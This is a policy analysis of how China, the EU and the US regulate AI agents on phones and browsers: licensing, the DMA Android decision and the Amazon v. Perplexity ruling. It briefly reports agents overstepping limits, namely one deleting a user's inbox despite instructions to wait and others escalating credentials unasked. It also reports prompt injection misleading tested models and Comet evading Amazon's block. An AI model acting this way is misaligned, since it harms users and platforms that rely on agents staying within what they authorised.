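The notice applies to phones, tablets, wearables and other telecom devices with a preinstalled agent. The ministry wants closer control of permissions, communication functions, data security, users' rights and how agents carry out tasks, according to the Xinhua report *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026).

每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) carries the fullest wording of the testing rules. A device with a preinstalled agent must now go through these checks:

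1. **Compatibility.** The test verifies, against the relevant standards, that the agent works properly with the device.
2. **Fraud.** Someone must assess the risk that criminals will use the device and its agent for fraud, and evaluate its anti-fraud functions before it goes on sale.
3. **Important communications.** The device must meet the state's requirements for these, a term that normally covers government and emergency traffic.
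4. **Identity.** The agent should have a unique identity code.

A fraud evaluation before sale could catch an agent that helps with an obvious scam, but it won't help a bank's app tell the agent's taps from the owner's. The reports also give no pass mark, so it is hard to judge how demanding the evaluation will be.

The compatibility check is probably better at finding crashes and misplaced taps than at finding dangerous actions that an agent takes without being asked. On the day of the notice, the China Academy of Industrial Internet warned about agents that find and use more powerful credentials without asking the user. Such an agent might delete files without leaving any record of approval. A laboratory that runs a list of ordinary tasks could easily miss this behavior, since it may occur only when the agent meets an obstacle. None of the reports on the notice mentions a specific test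 for prompt injection, though such a test might fit under data security.

Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing's Zhongguancun district, thinks reliability is the hardest problem because agents face unfamiliar screens and vague requests. He told 李雁争 (2026), in *智能体终端准入新规落地*, that a mandatory national standard should require independent security audits before a device gets network access. He also wants agents to process data on the phone where possible and delete it from servers after use. The published requirements include neither the audits nor these data rules.

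### The identity code

The code comes from GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven national standards on connections between agents. They cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent description and discovery, interaction, and tool calls. According to 周 (2026), in *依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, more than 70 companies, universities and institutes helped draft them, and the standards body had handed out the first nodes for identity codes by late July.

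When an agent deals with other systems, it would use its code along with an account, credentials and an identity check (祝, 2026, *智能体互联网从概念走向落地*). If an agent booked a ride through an agent-app interface, the ride-hailing company could then see which agent had called. Android 17 withholds that information from apps, so the Chinese approach would give app companies more information than Android 17 does.

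The benefit is much smaller for screen automation. A simulated tap carries no identity code, so the phone would need a separate way to pass the code to the app. The reports on the notice don't describe one.

The legal force of the code is also unclear. Like the standard that grades AI devices, GB/Z 185-2026 is only guidance, and under the notice agents "should refer to" the series. But the ministry can give weight to guidance in licensing decisions, and a phone maker that wants its phone on sale before a holiday is unlikely to object.

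The code can help trace agents' actions, but it can't settle who is responsible for security problems, although 李雁争 expects it to do both. Knowing which agent ordered a car doesn't show whether the user, the model or a planted message caused the order. Two days before the notice, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference that responsibility is hard to assign when agents learn, change and call other agents. The standards body still has to write standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them.

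### Updates after the phone is on sale

The November notice requires the maker to keep the device consistent with what the ministry approved, since a license would mean little if the maker could replace the agent after approval. If the device changes significantly, the maker must report the change and have the device tested as required.

Updates sent over the internet have their own procedure. Some makers used to send out new functions before filing the paperwork, according to 李雁争. Makers must now give the ministry a plan in advance that states the timing, the number and kind of users, and the safeguards.

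The reports differ on what happens next. In 周's account, the maker draws up a plan, goes through expert assessment and consultation, and then offers the service. In People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), the maker carries out the update, submits a report, and may formally offer the service only after the ministry has organized the assessment. The two accounts are consistent if the maker first updates a limited group of phones as a trial, then waits for approval before a general release. The requirement to specify the number and kind of users supports this reading.

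A staged release is a sensible way to test an agent, because real users do things that laboratory testers don't anticipate. It also goes further than a certificate that covers only one version. But expert review takes time, and a maker that discovers its agent can be hijacked needs to fix the flaw within hours. The reports mention no fast track for security fixes. Zhu Keli, an economist at a private research institute, expects only a small rise in development and production costs in the short term. That seems right for the paperwork, but it leaves out the effects of delay.

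The largest gap is that the provider can change the model on its servers without updating the phone. The ministry could treat this as a significant change, but the reports describe updates that makers push to devices.

### Consent from the apps

Under the notice, app stores are to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents call their apps. People's Daily Online reports that without a declaration of consent, an agent may not "forcibly" call or retrieve the app.

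This conflicts with SAEP, which treats a developer's silence as consent. For example, JD.com was not on the Doubao team's refusal list, but on a plain reading, its silence would no longer be enough to give the assistant access to its shopping app.

Agent providers such as ByteDance could argue from the word "forcibly" that an assistant acting on the user's instructions does not force anything, and that the ban covers only agents that evade an app's defenses. That reading is possible but strained. A declaration of consent would have little purpose if an agent could enter an app without one whenever the user asked, and 李雁争 describes the rule as a ban on calls without the developer's authorization. It is less certain whether "call" includes tapping through an app's screen. A rule that excluded screen automation would not address the main dispute, since that is what the app companies objected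 to.

So the ministry has moved towards dual authorization, at least for agents on licensed devices. The three-tier scheme in the May Opinions covered only the user and the agent. Banks and chat apps get the protection they wanted without writing to each agent provider. Small developers also benefit, because they no longer lose the chance to decide if they miss an email.

Agents now can't use even harmless apps if the developer hasn't made a declaration, which hurts agent providers and users who want their errands done. App stores can reduce this problem by asking for the declaration whenever a developer uploads a new version. Most active developers would then answer, and the apps still without a declaration would mainly be abandoned ones.

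The stores have a conflict of interest, however. Xiaomi's store, for example, would collect the declarations that determine what Xiaomi's own agent and competing agents may do. A store could word the question so that developers agree to its own agent and refuse the others. The reports don't explain whether one declaration covers every agent or whether stores will share the answers. A single register would save developers from signing the same declaration in every store.

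The notice, as reported, also does not require developers to give reasons for refusing access. Tencent and Alibaba can continue to refuse ByteDance, so a phone that passes every test may still be unable to order anything from Taobao. Anyone who thinks such a refusal abuses market power has to rely on competition law.

The ministry can enforce the rules most easily against phone makers, because it can withhold their licenses. It has less power over an agent provider that makes no phones, such as ByteDance, and the notice, like the Opinions, can't create fines of its own. But the ministry could pressure ZTE, which needs a license for its next phone and would have to get ByteDance to comply.

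### Agents installed later and agents on computers

The license covers devices with a preinstalled agent. If a user buys an ordinary phone and later downloads an agent, that phone has not gone through any agent tests.

The November notice applies to such agents indirectly. Their developers must test them with each device and operating system and list the compatible device models in the agents' settings. Stores may not offer a version that is incompatible with the user's phone. If an agent already in a store hasn't completed this work or has security problems, the store must demand corrections by a deadline or remove it.

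These duties are lighter than those for preinstalled agents. 李雁争 ties the fraud assessment to network access testing, so a downloaded agent is apparently exempt. This is partly reasonable because such an agent can't obtain the INJECT_EVENTS permission, but it can still request use of the accessibility service. Users can also install an agent from a website without any app store checks.

An ordinary desktop computer is not a telecom device and needs no network access license, so OpenClaw can run on one without any of the tests that a watch with an agent must pass. If the user connects OpenClaw to a Chinese company's public AI service, that company will normally have filed its model with the regulator. The regulator will have examined the model's answers, but not what happens when OpenClaw gives the model control of the user's files.

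The ministry issued security advice about OpenClaw in March, and the Guangzhou Internet Court issued an injunction over another open-source agent. Both acted after people had already installed the software. That may be unavoidable for programs that anyone can copy, but it leaves controls tighter on phones, where a manufacturer is already responsible for the agent, than on computers, where often nobody is.

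### Rules in preparation

As of early December 2026, China had no statute specifically on agents. The State Council's legislative plan for the year called for faster work on AI law, and Wang expects narrow laws on typical risks to come before a comprehensive one. The plan also covered data, algorithms and cybersecurity, so rules for agents might end up in several laws.

Work on standards is moving faster. The cybersecurity committee has drafted a guide on agents' interactions, and the market regulator and the industry ministry are coordinating 146 national AI standards projects, including some on security in finance, education and healthcare. Wang Zhiqin, a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said in July that the technology, standards and business models for connecting agents were all still exploratory. A mandatory standard written now could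 require a method before anyone knows whether it works.

Beijing is trying a more gradual approach. In October, 孙 reported that four city agencies had issued ten measures on agents, including a plan to explore supervision by type and level of risk. The city also wants to open shared facilities where developers can test their agents against attacks. Graded supervision would suit phone agents, since one that sets alarms doesn't need the same examination as one that can enter a banking app. The city would first have to decide whether to grade an agent by the permissions it holds or by the tasks its provider advertises. Permissions are the safer basis, because an attacker can use any permission the agent holds.

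## The European Union's duty to open the operating system

Chinese phone makers can keep a competitor's agent out of their operating systems, and most did when ByteDance asked for deep access. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest digital platforms, requires Google and Apple to give competitors the access that their own assistants have. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, set out what Google must do for AI assistants on Android. Google has until August 2027 to do most of it and is challenging the decision in court. Apple has kept its new Siri off iPhones in the EU.

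### Equal access and its exception

The DMA applies to gatekeepers, platform companies so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The Commission then names the services that the duties cover. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* lists the covered operating systems as Google's Android, Apple's iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft's Windows, but not Apple's macOS.

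Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let other companies' services use the same operating-system features as its own services, free of charge. If Gemini can open a taxi app in the background and tap through it, a rival assistant must be able to do this equally well. A rival could not claim this ability under Article 6(7) if Google gave it to no assistant.

The one exception is that a gatekeeper may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, as the European Commission explains, but it has to justify them. The Commission read this exception narrowly in a March 2025 decision on headphones, watches and other devices that connect to iPhones. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission found that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as separate justifications, and that a gatekeeper can't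 restrict other companies merely because it doesn't trust them.

The July decision on Android is a "specification", which sets out how a gatekeeper must comply without alleging a breach. It is binding but carries no fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google ignored it, the Commission could open a separate case and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

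### What Google must open

The decision covers 11 features in four groups, described in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. For five of the features, Google may require a rival to get a certificate first.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant gets | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button or navigation handle | Opens when the user presses and holds it | No |
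| | Wake word | Its own equivalent of "Hey Google", even with the screen off | No |
| Context | App data stored on the phone | One place to search the data that apps and the user have chosen to share | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | Can make suggestions unprompted, using such things as screen contents and location | Yes |
| | Ambient data | Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
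| Actions | Structured integration | Can call functions that apps publish | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Can operate apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| | System integration | Can change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Google's on-device models | Can use the AI models built into Android | No |
| | Its own on-device models | Can run them under the same conditions as Google's | No |
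| | Background execution | Can keep working when the user isn't looking at it | No |

**Invocation** matters because people tend to use whichever assistant they can reach fastest. Google can't require a rival assistant to be the phone's default before giving it access. Users will also be able to keep several assistants listening for different wake words, which Google must provide by Android 19, and no later than 1 August 2028. Everything else is due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027.

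The **context** features would let a rival show a flight number during a phone call or suggest a restaurant in the middle of a chat. Google may require a certificate before a rival taps anything, but the rival needs only the user's consent, on the same terms as Google's own services, to receive a live view of the screen. An agent can see so much on a whole screen that live access should require a certificate too.

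For **actions**, Google must open both AppFunctions and Computer Control, the framework behind Gemini's screen automation. Assistants that users download themselves could then use Computer Control, which removes preloaded assistants' current advantage. Rivals also get access to eight Google apps, including Gmail, Maps and Calendar.

The **resources** group could help protect privacy, because a rival that can run its own model on the phone, with as much memory and processing time as Google's, has less need to send screenshots to its own servers.

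These duties also cover Android phones from other manufacturers, including Samsung's phones and those that Xiaomi sells in Europe with Google's version of Android. Google has to do the engineering itself rather than pass it on to the manufacturers. Manufacturers may still preinstall their own assistants and change the system's appearance, as long as this doesn't hinder rivals. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time.

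### Which assistants qualify

Google can set conditions for the five restricted features, but they must be objective and treat all applicants alike, and Google can't add commercial demands. An assistant that meets the conditions becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". *Keeping the Gate* quotes several of the conditions. The assistant must be able to autonomously interpret and act on what its user wants, and must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for testing the assistant's resilience. Services that don't use AI can apply through a separate process.

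The timetable is short:

- By 1 February 2027, Google publishes draft terms for comment.
- By 1 May 2027, it publishes the final terms and begins to accept applications.
- Each applicant gets a decision within four weeks.

Google and independent bodies will certify assistants. But Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates and appoints whoever hears appeals, as Wolters Kluwer points out. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm. OpenAI, for example, may therefore have to prove that ChatGPT is safe through a process designed by Google, which makes the rival assistant Gemini.

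*Keeping the Gate* argues that these conditions contradict the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple and are too vague for the Commission to check. It also criticizes the final text for dropping several of the draft's references to specific programming interfaces, which outsiders could have tested, and for requiring fewer public reports from Google. The criticism about reports is hard to rebut, because developers who can't see what Google is building can't warn the Commission if it falls short.

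The complaint about vagueness is weaker. A fixed technical test would be easy to supervise but poor at finding unsafe agents, as the *MobileProbe* results suggest, so someone has to judge whether an agent is safe. It would be better if Google didn't choose that person and Gemini had to pass the same review.

EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing published before the decision, proposed taking the standard from legislation instead. Any app would get ordinary access, while deep access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. This would leave Google much less room to write conditions that suit itself. However, most of the Act's duties don't apply until 11 December 2027, four months after Google's main deadline. The Act also covers digital products in general, so it has no ready test of whether an agent will obey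 a planted instruction.

### Whether an app can refuse

Whose consent an assistant needs depends on how it accesses an app. With structured integration, the European Commission says, an assistant can perform only tasks that "the apps and the user have chosen to make available". The same condition applies to app data stored on the phone. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent.

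China uses the term "dual authorization" for requiring consent from both the user and the app's developer. The EU in effect requires this when an assistant uses an app's interfaces, but not when it operates the app through the screen. A food delivery company therefore can't keep assistants out just by publishing no functions, because a certified assistant may still open the app and order dinner. China's November notice, by contrast, forbids agents from forcibly calling an app whose developer hasn't declared consent.

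The delivery company can still rely on its contract terms and its own technical controls, because Article 6(7) binds Google and doesn't require anyone else to serve an agent. It may also be able to persuade Google to leave its app off the list of apps that Gemini can operate. Rivals are entitled to the access Gemini gets, so this would probably keep certified rivals out as well. Google would need to publish a procedure for such requests before a small developer could use this option.

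An app company that allowed Gemini but refused every other assistant would be a harder case. If Google enforced that choice, equal access could give rival assistants very little in the most popular apps. If Google didn't, the company would have to detect the other assistants itself, which app companies in China have found difficult.

### Google's court challenge and the security dispute

Google Ireland and Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert lists the case, T-639/26, as pending. Such an action doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so Google must keep preparing for 2027 unless the court orders otherwise.

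Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports Google's argument that the Commission's orders would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks. Google is also contesting a second decision of the same date, on sharing search data with competitors. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, describes Google's complaint that rivals could see poorly anonymized personal searches, but this complaint concerns the search-data decision, not assistants.

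Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). That is true of installing an assistant and chatting with it, but Google's current rules largely reserve the ability to operate other apps for preloaded assistants.

Apple, which fears similar demands on the iPhone, made the most detailed security case. In its response to the draft measures, Apple (2026) argued that letting one app control others breaks the sandbox, so malware in one app could reach the whole phone. It cited SharkBot, a banking trojan that used Android's accessibility functions to intercept security codes and start transfers. It also cited a competition in which text planted in ordinary emails and documents misled all 13 leading models tested. To show that an agent can fail without an attacker, Apple described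 how OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta in February 2026 after she had told it to wait for confirmation.

Apple's main complaint was that the draft relied on consent screens. It argued that people can't realistically judge how several permissions in several apps will interact, and that the draft seemed to give Google no way to exclude a developer it knew to be dishonest. The objection to consent screens is fair, since even an explicit ban from the user didn't reliably stop the agents that Wu and colleagues tested.

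The Commission answered much of this in the final decision by adding certification and suspension. It also points out that EU privacy and security law still applies, and that users choose which assistants to install and what each may access. But two of Apple's objections still apply because they concern features that need no certificate. Apple objects to the live feed from the phone's sensors, and it warns that an assistant opened over a banking app could display a fake login page. An attacker would first have to get the user to install the assistant, as attackers already do with banking trojans.

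*Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission may have softened its reading of the law because it considers agents riskier than headphones. That would be a sensible reason, but it leaves the Commission in an awkward position in court, where Google can argue that the Commission has now accepted the security concerns it dismissed in Apple's case.

Critics also dispute the economics. ICLE, a law and economics research center, warned that the draft would force Google to give up something that sets Android apart, and so weaken competition between Google and AI companies such as OpenAI. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a think-tank paper, called the draft well targeted because it covered the access points an assistant needs to work properly on a phone. The second view is more convincing because about 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, and an AI company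 can't easily counter Gemini's advantage by building its own operating system.

### Apple withholds Siri AI

Apple has not received a decision on AI assistants like the one Google received. The Android measures don't bind Apple, but Article 6(7) does, because iOS and iPadOS are on the Commission's list. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says that launching it would require the company to let any assistant read users' private data and control their apps without essential protections.

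EU customers can still use Siri AI on a Mac, where the DMA doesn't require Apple to share Siri's access. Apple therefore objects to sharing that access rather than to Siri having it.

Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent. A rival assistant would ask Apple's agent to book a taxi, and Apple's agent would make the booking without giving the rival the underlying data or control. Like Aura, the Tsinghua design, this would limit what a hijacked assistant could do. But the rival could never perform better than Apple's intermediary, and Apple could see what its competitors' customers ask for.

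Apple also wanted to launch Siri AI first and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had asked for an exemption instead (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*). The Commission says Apple is free to launch if rivals get equivalent features with the user's consent (Commission Q&A, reported by Techopedia).

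Eighteen months is a long head start in a market where people are only now choosing an assistant. Still, the July decision gave Google almost 13 months and the right to vet competitors, so the Commission accepts some delay and screening. The cases differ because Gemini was already on Android phones, while Apple wanted to introduce a new advantage and share it later. iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) reported on 1 July that Cook had met Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, to look for a solution.

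Apple's choice shows a weakness in any equal-access rule, since a gatekeeper can also comply by giving the feature to nobody. Daring Fireball's *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026) suggests that Google could do the same by reducing Gemini to an ordinary app in the EU, and predicts that new features will reach Europe late or never. Google has more to lose than Apple, because it wants people to use Gemini on as many phones as possible. But by November 2026, it had not launched Gemini's screen automation in any EU country and was not preparing to do so.

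### The WhatsApp case

The owner of an app can also shut out rival assistants, and Article 6(7) doesn't cover that. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface. From 15 January 2026, companies whose main product is an AI assistant could no longer use the interface to chat with WhatsApp's users, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app.

The Commission opened an investigation into Meta on 4 December 2025 under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta formal objections and said it intended to order Meta to give rivals access while the investigation continued. In March Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year if they paid a fee.

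This case is about chatbots that people message inside WhatsApp. It wouldn't give a phone's agent the right to open WhatsApp and read the chats. It matters to agents because it shows that the EU can act against an app company that allows its own assistant in its app but shuts out others. In such a case, the Commission has to prove dominance and abuse, much as under Chinese antitrust law, which takes far longer than applying a duty already in the DMA.

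### Data protection and the AI Act

When Google must give another company's assistant access to its operating system, that company still has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. The company needs a legal basis for all the personal data it collects, and may collect only what the task requires. A company that uploads whole screenshots will struggle to show that it needed everything in them.

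Other people's data is harder to handle lawfully than the phone owner's. The GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes, which usually covers the owner but not the agent provider, and the owner can't consent on a friend's behalf. For ordinary messages, the provider might argue that its legitimate interests outweigh the friend's. Processing health data requires one of a short list of special exceptions, and none obviously fits an assistant that came across the data while looking for an address. The safest course is to blank out or discard such material on the phone before anything reaches a server.

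The AI Act adds less, and its duties take effect in stages. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. From the same date, people who deal directly with an AI system must be told that it is AI, unless that is obvious. This could matter when an agent messages a taxi driver who assumes the passenger is typing. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they don't normally cover an assistant that runs errands.

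Apple argued that the Android measures conflict with the AI Act because they would make Google create risks that the Act requires it to reduce. This seems overstated, because the duty concerns the risks of a company's own most powerful models. If ChatGPT operates a taxi app on an Android phone, OpenAI is responsible for the model. Apple's argument about the Cyber Resilience Act is stronger, since that law requires makers of operating systems to limit the ways an attacker can get in, and each feature Google opens adds another way in.

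## Court rulings and voluntary guidance in the United States and Singapore

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Markets Act's duty to open phone operating systems to rival assistants. In the main American dispute over agents, Amazon is suing to keep an agent out of its online store. In August 2026 a federal appeals court set aside an order that would have barred the agent. The US government is working on voluntary technical standards for agents, and Singapore has published a voluntary framework for organizations that use them.

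### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant. A user can ask it to find something on Amazon and buy it through the user's own account. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the appeals court's description of the process:

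1. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's page, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which contacts Amazon for the next page.

The Doubao assistant operates phone apps in much the same way.

Amazon had already objected to an earlier Perplexity shopping service. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) writes that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon detected Comet's agent in the store and put up a technical barrier. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a version of Comet within 24 hours that got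 around the barrier.

Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Amazon said Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

In its letter, Amazon cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data. It also complained that the agent might not choose the best price and didn't offer to add products to existing deliveries. Like the Chinese shopping apps, Amazon had advertising income to protect. Perplexity publicly called Amazon's legal threat "bullying", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon sued on 4 November 2025.

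### The anti-hacking claim and the injunction

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damage.

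Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this ruling a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. If the company continues after receiving a letter telling it to stop, its access is unauthorized. No court had yet applied the rule to AI agents.

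Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco did so on 9 March 2026, though she thought it was a close question. Courthouse News quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". Her reasoning amounted to requiring dual authorization, from both the user and Amazon.

The judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from customers' password-protected accounts and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Perplexity asked her to make Amazon post a bond against Perplexity's possible losses and based the amount, $1 billion, on its own market valuation. She refused, partly because the order didn't affect the whole company, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's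 accounts*. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction on the day it was due to take effect, so Comet's users never lost access because of it.

### Why the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside

At the hearing in June, the appeals judges asked who had "accessed" Amazon. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, and said that much depended on the right analogy (Stockopedia).

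On 4 August the three judges unanimously rejected that analogy and held that Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims. Their reasoning went as follows:

1. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Only the user's browser does.
2. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't amount to entering Amazon's computers. The user enters them, with the Assistant's help.
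3. The Assistant can't be the intruder, because the CFAA is about access by a person and the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced" it is.
4. Courts must read unclear criminal statutes in favor of the accused. Amazon's reading could have made customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in.

The California claim failed for the same reason. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that *Power Ventures* didn't control the outcome because Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers.

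The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm too abstract. Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the security risks Amazon described, according to HaystackID, an electronic-evidence company. A court needs evidence about the particular agent before it, not only research showing that planted text can hijack agents.

The result seems right for a criminal law, since asking software to shop in your own account is very different from hacking. But the court's distinction has little to do with how dangerous an agent is. If the same agent ran on Perplexity's servers and contacted Amazon from there, its access might count as Perplexity's, even if it bought the same headphones for the same customer. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to examine what each provider does to help its users, which he warns could lead to inconsistent outcomes and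 high legal costs.

### What the ruling left open

The court decided that Perplexity itself wasn't accessing Amazon, so it didn't need to decide whether Perplexity had authorization. It did not hold that a user's consent overrides a website's refusal, which makes the ruling less useful to opponents of dual authorization than it first appears.

The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for agents. They left open several other questions:

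- **Contract.** A footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.
- **Other claims.** Perplexity could still be liable for a tort (a civil wrong), such as interfering with Amazon's property or contracts. WSGR Data Advisor also mentions the federal copyright law's ban on getting around technical protections.
- **Disguise.** The court didn't decide whether Perplexity should have identified its agent.
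- **Autonomy.** An agent that acts more independently of its user might be treated differently.

If the user is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon could suspend the user's account or even sue. Suspension seems the more realistic threat, because suing shoppers would be bad for business. Goldman sees a danger in letting websites control access by contract, because people could break terms they have never read. He also sees Amazon's side, because Amazon had clearly said that it didn't want this agent.

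### What has happened since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case then continued in Chesney's court, where it is still undecided.

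Within two weeks, on 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. A contract claim is simplest against the customers who accepted Amazon's terms. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted them, or find another legal basis such as interference with its contracts.

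The new complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that conflicts with evidence from its own servers. This accusation could matter a great deal if the statement was about how those servers communicate with Amazon, because the ruling depends on the servers having no direct connection to Amazon.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse couldn't see passwords or payment methods.

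Amazon could block Muse because the August ruling doesn't require a website to serve an agent. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, but the company evidently found a way to recognize it. But Perplexity got around Amazon's earlier barrier in a day, so a company that relies on blocking may have to keep updating its barriers.

### From a browser to an operating system

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning applies quite well to an agent built into a phone. Suppose the agent orders a taxi by tapping through a ride-hailing app. The agent provider's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, and the app on the user's phone contacts the ride-hailing company's servers. As with Comet, the provider's servers never contact the company's servers directly, so the user is probably the one accessing them.

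The INJECT_EVENTS permission doesn't change this. It lets the agent control the owner's phone, while Amazon's claim concerned Amazon's computers. The phone maker's decision to grant the permission might even help the provider, because it shows that the agent didn't break into the operating system.

Three differences could still lead a court to another result:

- **Who starts the task.** The court treated the user as the person acting because the Assistant followed the user's directions. That is harder to say of an assistant that comes with the phone and acts on its own suggestion.
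- **Where the agent runs.** A provider that ran a copy of the taxi app on its own servers would contact the ride-hailing company directly. WSGR Data Advisor advises agent companies to avoid such connections.
- **Whether the owner agreed.** The CFAA protects people's phones as well as companies' servers. An agent that turned on accessibility services without telling the owner, as some Chinese phones did, might be accessing the phone without authorization.

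The ruling also makes agent-app interfaces riskier for providers under the CFAA than tapping through the app on the user's phone, even though interfaces give the app's company more control. If a provider's server calls a ride-hailing company's server through an interface, the provider is plainly the one making contact. This is lawful while the company permits it, but continuing after the company withdraws permission could violate the CFAA under *Power Ventures*.

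The decision binds federal trial courts only in the Ninth Circuit's nine western states and Pacific territories. Those states include California, so the decision affects many American technology companies. It offers little help in China, where the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an open-source agent's developer to stop evading a platform's technical protections. The American judges never had to decide whether Perplexity's evasion was lawful.

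### No statute on agents' access

No federal or state law appears to deal specifically with AI agents' access to other companies' software, but the CFAA can still apply to a provider that contacts a website directly without permission. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in saying that websites now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

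Some narrower laws may also apply to agents. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 forbids bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. An agent that bypassed those controls to buy extra concert tickets could break that law, but one that compared headphone prices would not. App companies can also refuse agents access for commercial reasons unless competition law or a contract prevents them.

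### NIST's work on agent identity and security

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began several projects on agents in early 2026. These projects could eventually give companies a shared way to recognize agents and limit what they do.

In January the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents. The request covered prompt injection, models that an attacker has tampered with, and models that do harm without an attacker. The center also asked how developers can measure an agent's security and how the systems around it can restrict and monitor its access.

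In February NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization. It proposed a project to test how existing standards, including OAuth, could do four things:

- tell agents apart from people and from one another
- give each agent only the authority it needs
- link the agent to the person it acts for
- record what it did.

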